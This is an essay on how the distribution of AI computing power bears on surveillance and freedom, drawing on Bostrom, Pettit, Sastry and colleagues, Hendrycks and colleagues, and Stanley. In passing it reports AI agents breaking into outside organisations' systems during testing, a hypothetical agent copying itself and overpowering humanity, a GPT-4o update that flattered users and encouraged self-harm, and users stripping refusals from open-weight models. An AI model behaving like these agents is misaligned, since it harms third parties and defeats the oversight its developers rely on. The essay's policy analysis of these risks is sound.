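# Surveillance, autonomy and the distribution of computing power in the governance of advanced AI

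## What computing power has to do with surveillance and autonomy

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity that developers use to build and run AI models. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips of a standard type. Advanced AI needs a great deal of it. Most of it is in large data centres, and a few companies own most of these. Whoever holds computing power can use it to monitor others or to avoid being monitored, but holding it may also lead others to monitor them. Whether many more people and countries should have their own computing power is therefore a difficult question for AI governance. Having it might make them safer from surveillance by states and companies, but it might also give them dangerous abilities, which states would respond to with more surveillance than before.

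Developers need computing power to train models and to run them. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs are good enough, and it occupies thousands of chips at once. Running the finished model, called inference, takes very little computing power per answer, but the total across all answers is large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI has around a billion users and that about half of the company's computing in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training.

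### One question, two computers

A nurse who suspects that her hospital is billing for treatments it never gave might ask a chatbot whether the papers in her bag count as evidence, and what could happen to her if she copied them. The chatbot runs on a company's servers.

The company can read her words because its servers ordinarily have to process them unencrypted to answer them, and it may keep a record afterwards. Anyone who can compel the company or break into it, such as a court, an intelligence service or a thief, can then read the record too. The company can also refuse her by training the model to decline such questions, putting a filter in front of it, or closing her account. A government can, in effect, refuse her too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a private letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, restricting foreign access to its newest model. According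 to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Claude Fable 5 went live on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday, apparently because of worries that users could get round its refusals.

The same arrangement gives the company a chance to stop serious misuse. If a customer asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen, the company can block the answer, ban the customer, report the customer to the police, and fix the filter for all users the same day.

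Now suppose the nurse asks at home, using an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. She runs it on her own desktop, which is called local inference, so her question never leaves the machine and no provider sees it. Someone who seizes or infects her machine can still read the question, but they have to target her specifically, because there is no archive of everybody's questions to search. Nobody can enforce a refusal, either. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some questions, but she can train the refusals out or download a copy from someone who already has, and the developer cannot recall the file.

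A man next door to the nurse who wants the pathogen gets the same protection. No company stands between him and the model, so anyone hoping to stop him has to do it elsewhere, for instance when he orders materials, or has to have kept a capable enough model out of his reach. Home computers run smaller models than data centres do, which helps for now, though how long it will keep helping is disputed. But the nurse and her neighbour both have privacy because the model runs on their own computers, and no setting on the machine can protect her privacy without also protecting his.

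### Computing that watches, hides and gets counted

Surveillance here means the systematic collection and analysis of information about people to influence, manage or control them. States do it through police forces, intelligence agencies and welfare offices, and companies do it to their customers and employees. State and corporate surveillance are hard to separate in practice, since a state can buy or demand the information a company has gathered.

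The most obvious role of computing power in surveillance is in watching people. Recording people became cheap long ago, but somebody still had to listen to the tapes. A model can transcribe, translate, sort and summarise them instead, so the price of inference limits how many conversations a watcher can follow. Much AI hardware already does similar work for commercial purposes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists content and advertising recommendation among the main uses of AI chips at Meta and Google, often with large models of the same family that underlies chatbots. This is surveillance on the definition above, although Epoch does not call it that, because the systems analyse what people do in order to influence what they look at and buy.

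Computing power can also help people escape surveillance, as it did for the nurse at her desktop, and governments monitor computing power itself. On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued a rule on rented computing abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard measure. The bureau treats a data centre that does not answer questions about its customers as a possible violator.

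That last provision requires sellers of computing to verify who is buying, a form of customer identification modelled on the know-your-customer rules for banks. It shows how watching machines turns into watching people, since the bureau aims to control chips but the data centre has to produce information about its clients. The rule also exempts computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", and nobody can check a claim to that exemption without learning something about what the client runs. The threshold is far above anything in a private home, so the nurse has nothing to fear from this rule. She can fairly ask whether rules of this type would keep such high thresholds and their original purpose. ChinaTalk worries instead that the Commerce Department will not enforce the rule at all.

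### Freedom under a kindly watcher

Individual autonomy is a person's ability to form and act on her own judgements without others controlling or deterring her. Collective autonomy is the ability of a community or country to set its own rules and run its own institutions. Surveillance can damage either one even if nobody is punished. If the nurse never asks her question because she expects that someone may read it, she has lost some autonomy, even if the company would never have looked.

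Political philosophers disagree about how much freedom a person loses when someone watches her but does nothing. On the older of two views, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. On the other, which Philip Pettit has done most to develop, a person or group is free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Pettit calls the lack of this freedom domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it does not.

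Suppose a provider stores every conversation its customers have. Its managers are decent people who have never opened a file without good cause, sold one, or closed an account out of spite. But the terms of service let them change the policy whenever they like, and no customer could find out in time or do anything about it. The customers are as free as they would be without the archive if freedom is non-interference, but not if it is non-domination, because only the managers' good character restrains their power over the customers.

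The standard example in this literature is slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* presents a hypothetical case in which a well-meaning master mostly leaves his slaves alone. One of them studies the master's moods, stays on his good side, and so suffers less and less interference. The non-interference view implies that this man is growing freer. Republicans, as philosophers in Pettit's camp are called, think this is absurd, because he has become better at living under the master's power while that power is as great as ever. Far less is at stake for a user who learns which phrasings will not trip a chatbot's filter, but the power relation has the same structure. Elsewhere the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the republican ideal as having nobody stand over you, not even a "benevolent and protective despot".

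The idea extends to whole countries. Suppose an empire hardly ever interferes in one of its colonies, and the colony then wins independence and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. A strict believer in non-interference has to say that freedom fell, while republicans say it rose, because the empire could have interfered whenever it liked. A country that rents all its AI from abroad, on good terms and without trouble, is in roughly the position of that colony before independence. Foreign users of Claude Fable 5 experienced what that position is like over the course of one week.

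Critics going back to William Paley in 1785 deny that domination is a separate evil, arguing that non-domination is an obscure name for secure non-interference. On their view, if the archive's managers are certain never to misuse it, no one has grounds for complaint. Pettit answers that interference can be made unlikely either by improving the master or by reducing his power, and that only the second removes the dependence. The critics are right, though, that the idea has limits. A community that regulated life down to the smallest detail, always by known and properly controlled rules, would contain little domination, but few people would want to live there. So non-interference seems to matter as well, and republicans have not agreed on how to weigh the two.

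Whether a monitoring system could ever be compatible with freedom depends on what "arbitrary" power means. Republicans have proposed two tests. On the procedural test, power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it even when circumstances change. On the democratic test, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or through others. Pettit illustrates the democratic test with Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only at a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now frustrate her wishes, but he does not dominate her, because he acts on her instructions.

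The provider's archive passes the procedural test if nobody could open a file outside the rules without being caught and stopped. It passes the democratic test if the customers, or citizens acting for them, helped make the rules. An archive might pass one test and fail the other, but a promise of good behaviour is not enough to pass either.

The republican view gives reasons both for and against running AI on home computers, because Pettit's definition of domination covers private persons as well as states and companies. A neighbour who could mount a serious attack whenever he chose would hold uncontrolled power over everyone around him. Local inference frees the nurse from the provider's power, but if it gives her neighbour the means to mount such an attack, it may subject her to his power instead.

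### Four things that "distribution" can mean

People who call for a wider distribution of computing power may be asking for more people to own chips, rent them, use models, or have a say in how others use their chips. These arrangements differ greatly, most clearly in who can take that ownership, access or influence away.

Someone who owns chips decides what they run, and no cloud provider can switch them off. The owner still depends on electricity and on a manufacturer for replacements, but she keeps the chips she already has.

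A tenant rents chips from a cloud company, by the hour or by the year, and installs her own software on them. She can run an open-weight model without any AI developer seeing her queries. The cloud company knows who pays, how many chips she uses and when, and it can end the rental. Large tenants can lose access too. ChinaTalk reports that in early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials raised concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic are also tenants and own very little of the hardware they use.

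A user of a hosted model has an account, but not the chips or the model itself. Most people who say they have access to AI mean this kind of access. The nurse is in this position in the first half of her story, when a company can read what she writes and refuse her requests.

Having a say, unlike owning, renting or using computers, requires no hardware. Voters, regulators, courts and perhaps users' representatives could shape what owners may do with their machines, including what they may record. This comes closest to what the democratic test requires, but it is also the easiest to promise without delivering. Public and national computing programmes mix ownership, tenancy, use and voice in different proportions, so we can tell little from the label "public" or "national" alone about whose independence a programme serves.

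### Who holds computing power now

Ownership of the machines that run AI is much more concentrated than use of AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled a global dataset of large AI machines. The United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance in March 2025, and China about 15%. China's share had been about 20% at the start of 2019 and about 40% at the start of 2022, but the researchers could not tell whether that peak was real or came from gaps in their data. Private owners held about 85% of the total. On these figures, companies directly hold most of the computing power, so a state that wants to use or restrict it has to work largely through them.

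Newer estimates are based on chip deliveries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises an analysis of customs records from October 2026, reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese news story by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds from the same analysis that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, which is higher than its share of computing power because many of its chips are weaker models. The story muddles what kind of organisation Epoch is, so the 78% figure is a little uncertain until checked against the original analysis.

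Sorting by company gives a different picture of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count both and estimates a total equivalent to 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). It describes this as about an eighth of the world's supply, though 2.8 million is closer to a seventh of the 20 million it takes as the world total. The amount smuggled is substantial. Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million).

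| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of large AI machines located in the country | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| Computing power that ended up in the country since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power that the country's companies own | end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
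| Computing power within reach, including rented and smuggled chips | April 2026 | no estimate | about one eighth | ChinaTalk |

The Chinese figures vary so much mainly because they differ in whether they measure location, ownership or access. If a Chinese company rents an American-owned machine in Malaysia, that machine counts only in the last row. The United States is far ahead on every measure that covers it.

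The five companies in the table are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s. Epoch calculates these equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one of Google's recent chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Peak rates come from manufacturers' specifications, and real performance depends on the task, so the upward trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

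Among the developers of the most advanced models, Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind could easily rank above OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks that all five together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Other businesses could rent a good deal of the rest, much of which also belongs to the hyperscalers.

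For surveillance, the figures on ownership matter more than the figures on use. A government that wants to find a dangerous training run has only a few companies to ask, most of them under US authority. It could go to the same companies to read people's conversations or to cut off a foreign country. The shares also leave out ordinary desktops and phones, which matter a great deal to the nurse. They cover only the leading AI chips from a handful of makers, so millions more people could start running models locally without changing these percentages.

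Most of the debate falls into three positions. Supporters of monitoring large computers argue that the most dangerous AI needs so many scarce, countable chips that governments can oversee it at a limited number of sites and leave ordinary users alone. Supporters of spreading computing power argue that its few owners, and the governments that can pressure them, are a main source of danger, and that people and countries need machines nobody else can switch off. A third group wants to regulate conduct and build resilience rather than control hardware. They argue that societies should punish harmful acts, put legal limits on surveillance whatever machines it uses, and strengthen their defences against the attacks that still occur.

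## The case for monitoring large computers

Supporters of monitoring large computers usually consider it the mild option because it would leave ordinary users alone. People could use the models on their own desktops however they liked, as long as no model that fits on a desktop could help someone do serious harm.

The case for monitoring large computers has its roots in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that hardly mentions computing power. Bostrom asked what a society could do if somebody found an easy way to cause mass destruction, and concluded that in some cases it would have to watch everybody, all the time. The main argument for monitoring large computers is that it could keep society from ever needing such surveillance.

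### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. He imagines a world with different physics, in which anybody could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because other physicists would work it out. Confiscating glass and batteries would not work either, because there would always be more. Sooner or later some people would use the method, out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people flee the cities and live with police raids, paid informers and continuous digital monitoring.

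The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition is roughly the present one, and it has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests conflict. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

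Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A technology's danger depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Worries about AI and biology concern cases like a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. If the same five people could make one in a year, Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

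### Why Bostrom ends up with surveillance

Bostrom says the world could, in principle, protect itself by restricting technological development, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, or establishing effective global governance.

He thinks that stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. It makes more sense to hold back particular dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as systems that detect disease outbreaks early. That can buy time, but it does not solve the problem if defence remains much harder than attack.

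Changing people's motives would achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would carry out such an attack might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose there are 8,000 such people, about one in a million, and the number required is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Then only about 8% of the technologies that 8,000 attackers could turn into a disaster would need more than 4,000 of them, and reforming half the attackers would prevent the disaster only in those cases.

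Deterrence fails because some members of the apocalyptic residual do not mind being caught. Even if the police caught all of them after an attack, the city would already have been destroyed.

That leaves policing and global governance, and Bostrom thinks some threats would require both. If one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without effective policing would endanger all the others. Even if that country is otherwise well run and refuses to watch its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy, he compares it to a failed state that shelters terrorists. But more surveillance does not help with every danger. Where states gain by striking first, closer control of their citizens might even make war more likely.

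Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extremely effective policing could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and forwards anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. The nurse's desktop would give her no protection under this system, because the tag would record what she typed and what appeared on her screen.

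Bostrom calculates that if the yearly cost fell to around US$140 a person, the world could monitor its whole population for less than 1% of its economic output. The $140 is an illustration, since he does not work it out from the price of the parts. For the population of 2019 it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, which is under 1% of output only after adjusting for price differences between countries. More importantly, software has removed the main expense, the wages of the people watching. Bostrom thinks the system might even save money by reducing ordinary crime.

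### An argument with conditions attached

Bostrom argues for the panopticon only conditionally, though readers often take him to be recommending it. He says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Its strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and he does not try to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against surveillance.

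He also warns that surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its will on everyone else, and make people guarded and conventional because they expect someone to be recording them. A world government might be worse, he adds, because if the wrong group captured it, no other country would be left to show that things could be done differently.

Bostrom thinks that a surveillance system would take many years to build, but that there might be only hours or days of warning before it was needed. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for the next person who wanted to use it. One safeguard he suggests is to require permission from several independent parties before anyone can run it, though he is not sure how well that would work.

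He also expects that if a government waited until a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and a universal monitoring system would seem urgently necessary. A less intrusive system set up in calmer times might therefore reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it prevented the crisis or made a harsher system unnecessary. Anyone who values privacy then has a reason to look for the least intrusive measure that would prevent the crisis.

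### Uranium and glass

How intrusive prevention must be depends on what an attacker needs. Bostrom considers restricting access to materials and equipment an excellent way to deal with some threats. Such restrictions fail when too many parts of the economy need the ingredients, or when the ingredients are already widespread when someone discovers the dangerous use. Uranium enrichment is rare enough that inspectors can concentrate on it without searching people's homes, but glass is too common to control this way.

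Bostrom does not apply this point to AI chips, but the case for governing AI through computing power depends on it. That case assumes that advanced chips are closer to enriched uranium than to glass in how hard they are to obtain, and that they will stay that way long enough for governance to be useful.

Bostrom gives a similar example from biology. Machines that make DNA to order could help someone build a pathogen. He suggests that governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that sell it as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine. Scientists would still get their DNA, but somebody would check their orders. Using a hosted chatbot is much like ordering from one of these companies, while running a model on a home computer is like owning the machine. Bostrom warns that such targeted measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a time.

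### What makes computing power governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument that chips are a suitable thing to control. Five of its nineteen authors were affiliated with OpenAI, which such controls would affect, though the authors did not all endorse every claim. The paper compares computing power with the other main technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, and argues that four properties make it easier to govern than the others.

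Large-scale computing is hard to hide. Training or running an advanced model at scale often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. By contrast, a desktop computer running a model looks much like one doing anything else.

Computing power is also excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep someone from having it. Chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold because they are files that people can copy.

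Computing power is also quantifiable. Regulators can count chips and operations, so they can write a rule that applies only above a certain amount. It would be much harder to set a threshold for the cleverness of an algorithm. Sastry and colleagues say that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify, but this is truer for owners than for outsiders. The top of Epoch AI's estimated range for the number of chips smuggled into China was more than five times the bottom, which suggests that chips are much harder to count when someone is trying to hide them.

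Finally, a few companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication, and production of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Nobody can quickly set up a rival supply chain, so governments can apply a rule at just a few points.

These four properties belong to high-end data-centre chips, which is what Sastry and colleagues mean by AI chips. Home computers have hardly any of them. If dangerous AI needs data-centre chips, a government can leave home computers alone with little loss of safety, but the four properties won't help it find dangerous AI that doesn't need those chips.

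Governments could use this control for three purposes: to see who is developing and using AI, to influence who gets computing power, and to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss measures ranging from the modest, such as having developers and cloud companies report large training runs, to the intrusive, such as disabling chips remotely. They also discuss requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run could go ahead. They disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable, and they warn that small design details could determine whether a policy does more good than harm.

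### The risks its supporters list

The same authors name three unintended consequences that matter here. Monitoring could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the computing. Their proposed safeguards are unusually relevant to the nurse:

- Governments should leave small-scale AI computing, and computing that has nothing to do with AI, outside the controls.
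- They should develop and use methods of monitoring that preserve privacy.
- They should use controls on computing only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs.
- They should periodically review which technologies they control.
- They should back every control with limits on what officials may do and procedures for holding them to those limits.

The first safeguard protects ordinary people most, because under a rule that exempts home computers, no one has to inspect what is on them. The last safeguard resembles the procedural test of non-domination, under which effective rules known to everyone concerned must constrain power. Neither safeguard meets the democratic test, which would require giving the people under the system a share in making its rules.

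The safeguards are hard to reconcile with another part of the same analysis, where Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware may weaken controls, and that some specialised models could be dangerous without needing much computing power. As the computing needed for a given capability falls, dangerous models begin to fall below a threshold that once covered them. A government can then either keep its promise to leave small computers alone and accept the risk, or lower the threshold and regulate machines it had promised to ignore. A periodic review would at least force it to make this choice openly.

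### Three kinds of nonproliferation

Sastry and colleagues discuss a range of options without prescribing one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and keep the most dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

They base their case for restricting AI on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Everyone should have a technology that favours defenders, they argue, but few should have one that favours attackers and can cause damage that spreads without limit. Pathogens, for example, copy themselves faster than researchers can develop a cure. Operators of power and water systems often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years, because they cannot shut the system down or the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs only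 one of those flaws, so the defender has to fix them all. The argument applies less well to frequently updated software, as they acknowledge for the Chrome browser.

They also point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They fear that AI would supply the knowledge such a group lacked, and cite tests in which advanced models without safeguards outscored experts on many virology benchmarks. Those tests measured knowledge, so they don't show how far good answers would take a novice who still had to do the laboratory work.

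The first of their three pillars of nonproliferation is compute security, which means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. A seller would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit to check that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove any claim that they had scrapped chips. Changes to the chips' built-in software could add a check on which country they were in, and none of these measures would require anyone to read users' questions.

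The second pillar is information security. A finished model is a file, so controlling chips achieves little if someone can steal or download a model that is already dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want developers to guard the parameters of their most capable models much as governments guard information about weapons of mass destruction. The nurse could then run an open-weight model at home, but only one that her neighbour could not use to cause a catastrophe. She would be worse off if a more capable model would have given her better advice.

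AI security, the third pillar, covers safeguards on the models themselves. Companies would train models to refuse harmful requests and would watch for malicious use, as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to check the information AI companies collect about their customers' identities. The promise to spare everyone else from surveillance is hardest to keep here, because detecting malicious use means examining what users ask, whereas counting chips reveals little about the public. The nurse's question about copying hospital papers would pass through the same filter as her neighbour's question about pathogens. She could avoid the filter by using a weaker model at home, so the strategy protects her privacy best when she doesn't need the best AI.

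All three pillars depend on the claim that computing power largely determines what AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to build models and their performance on standard tests. This supports the idea that whoever has the most chips will tend to have the most capable models, but it does not show that any particular dangerous ability will always need that many chips. A terrorist needs only a model capable enough for the attack. Other critics of nonproliferation accept that it may delay proliferation, and would use the time to strengthen defences.

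The wider strategy also involves a good deal of spying. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to use threats of sabotage to deter one another from racing to build overwhelmingly powerful AI. Each state would need to know what its rivals are building, and the suggested methods include collecting information about the work of AI scientists and breaking into the phones and messaging software that AI companies use. Few members of the public would be targets, but the surveillance would intrude on engineers at leading laboratories.

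### When nobody meant to attack

Most of this reasoning assumes a person who wants to do harm. In 2026, however, developers were testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. No terrorist had acquired the chips or the model, and the developers had not intended to target those organisations.

The break-ins strengthened the argument for oversight and shifted its focus. Customer checks and smuggling controls keep computing power from people whom governments distrust, but the companies running these agents would pass almost any such check. To prevent another case, an overseer would need to know what approved developers were doing inside their own data centres. This monitoring is easier to reconcile with privacy because it concerns a company's experiments and need not involve its customers'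 conversations.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already imagined an agent, set loose by one individual, that copies itself to scattered data centres, pays for more computing with stolen money and eventually overpowers humanity. The break-ins were far less serious, but they weakened the assumption that somebody has to set an agent loose on purpose. They also gave a practical reason for keeping the most capable agents on large, known computers. A developer can cut the power to machines it controls, but nobody could do that to an agent running on thousands of strangers' desktops. But a policy that sends most chips to a few trusted companies does not protect against those companies' own mistakes unless outsiders can monitor them.

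### Whether the watcher is the greater danger

A state with enough power to prevent every catastrophe might itself cause one. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but urges extreme hesitation about ubiquitous surveillance. He points to the East German Stasi, the Soviet KGB and the Gulag, and suspects there are other solutions, though he does not say which he thinks most promising.

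A harder version of the objection is that governments have already killed millions of their own citizens, while the technology that would let one person destroy a city is still hypothetical. A government with a permanent duty to prevent catastrophe would need to stay in power to carry it out, so it could justify suppressing its opponents as a safety measure. Every faction would want to control that government, and the winner might have aims other than preventing catastrophe. Its officials might also be incompetent, and block a vaccine along with the dangerous research that made it necessary. Bostrom suggests some technical and institutional safeguards, but says little about how people would take such powers back.

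Bostrom defines the worst case as a technology that devastates civilisation by default, which means that ordinary defences have already failed. Critics who trust in vaccines and protective equipment are therefore partly addressing a different question, and their disagreement with him is about whether such technologies exist. Nielsen shows why experience cannot easily settle this by imagining a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire, and a warning of a planet-wide blaze would sound absurd until someone learned enough chemistry to start one. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this planet, but a long record of safe inventions would reassure its inhabitants until the fire started.

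Supporters of monitoring large computers also want to avoid a universal surveillance state, so they can accept nearly everything the critics say about one. A registry of data-centre chips contains information about a limited number of companies, and even a despot who inherited it would not learn from it what people say at home or whom they meet. Regulating too much is also easier to correct than regulating too little, because a legislature can repeal an unnecessary licensing rule but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies. If such a model then caused a disaster, the government would probably respond by watching individuals, which is what the critics fear most.

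Supporters of monitoring can also argue that an aspiring surveillance state would need a great deal of computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance might support a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. An international register of large computers could make it harder for a state to assemble the computers for such surveillance unnoticed, but a national register would not help citizens if the government running it was also building the surveillance system.

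This is a good reply to the fear of a universal panopticon, but it is weaker against the fear of domination. Nielsen is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens. A republican would answer that a powerful watcher who behaves well is in the same position as a kindly master. Nielsen asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while protecting liberty, and he does not propose these organisations as models for it. He observes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or effective competition, and have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives, so there is room for improvement. He leaves the design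 for later work.

Those ideas would be easier to try on a few large computers than on a whole population. Monitoring large computers would also give governments a reason to keep the number of owners small, because a few companies are easier to oversee than thousands. If powerful chips became much easier to obtain, governments would already have the registries, inspectors and legal powers, and the quickest response would be to extend them to smaller machines. Ordinary people's privacy would then depend on officials choosing to limit the system to data centres, even though it no longer caught the danger that had justified it.

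## The case for spreading computing power widely

Supporters of spreading computing power argue that people are free only if they can run capable AI on machines they control. They also do not want anyone's privacy to depend on officials choosing to leave home computers alone. A hosted assistant may be private, reliable and honest this year, but the company that runs it can change any of that without asking its users. The model at home also has to be good enough to help with important questions, or people will go back to the hosted one for them.

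Stanley (2025) makes a civil-liberties version of this case in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). He starts from George Orwell's remark that tanks favour despots, because they are complex and expensive to make, while muskets and rifles favour democracy. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, Stanley thought it looked like a tank. By 2025 he was more hopeful, because more companies could build language models and useful ones ran on ordinary computers.

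Stanley also borrows a comparison from Langdon Winner, who wrote about the politics built into technologies. Nuclear power needs hierarchy and tight security because it is large, complex and dangerous, whereas people can install solar panels in small numbers without risking a catastrophe. Stanley writes mostly about size and cost, but the comparison is also about danger. A small model that could help someone start a pandemic would need security as tight as a nuclear reactor's, even though it would be as inexpensive as a solar panel.

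The case rests on four arguments, about privacy of thought, independence from providers, checks on the powerful, and defence against attack. A reader could accept one and reject another.

### Thinking without an audience

People often need to try out an idea before they are ready to defend it. The legal scholar Neil Richards uses the term "intellectual privacy" for the protection this requires. He argues that people who think someone is watching what they read and discuss will keep to safe, conventional ideas, so surveillance harms their thinking before they have formed an opinion that could be censored.

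An AI assistant's logs reveal more of this early stage than a library's records do. The library might have a record that the nurse borrowed a book on employment law, while the assistant's log might contain the first draft of her complaint, the accusation she removed, and her worry that she is only angry with her manager.

One argument for spreading computing power widely starts from the claim that people cannot think freely if someone else can watch them do it. More and more people do part of their thinking with an AI assistant, and the provider of a hosted assistant can watch. On this argument, they need an assistant that no provider can watch, which for now mostly means running the model themselves. They would not need to run it themselves if engineers could build data-centre hardware that reliably prevented its owner from reading what it processed.

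Stanley (2025), in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, extends the point to personal archives. He thinks someone who wants a model to search years of her own emails, photos and documents has reason not to upload them, whatever the provider's contract promises. He also cites a security centre that advised the Trump administration to work with AI companies on sharing "suspicious patterns of user behavior". Hendrycks and colleagues propose something similar as a safeguard when they ask companies to watch for malicious use, but Stanley sees such monitoring as letting one more party read users' conversations.

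Stanley values the option of running one's own model as an escape valve, but admits that most people probably won't use it. Anyone can set up an email server, but nearly everybody uses Gmail or one of a few other big services because, as the founder of the messaging app Signal put it, "people don't want to run their own servers".

It is less clear how much the option of running a model locally helps people who never use it. A provider that might lose customers has a reason to respect their privacy, but only if they can tell when it doesn't, and they usually can't see who reads their files. If hardly anyone runs a model at home, doing so may also look suspicious. Anyone persuaded by the privacy argument should therefore want local models to be easy to use as well as legal.

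### A model that nobody else can change

A provider can withdraw a model, as happened to foreign users of Claude Fable 5, or change it while people are relying on it. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives this rollback as an example of something a developer can do only with a closed model. The rollback was surely right, but users had no say in either change and no way to keep a version they preferred.

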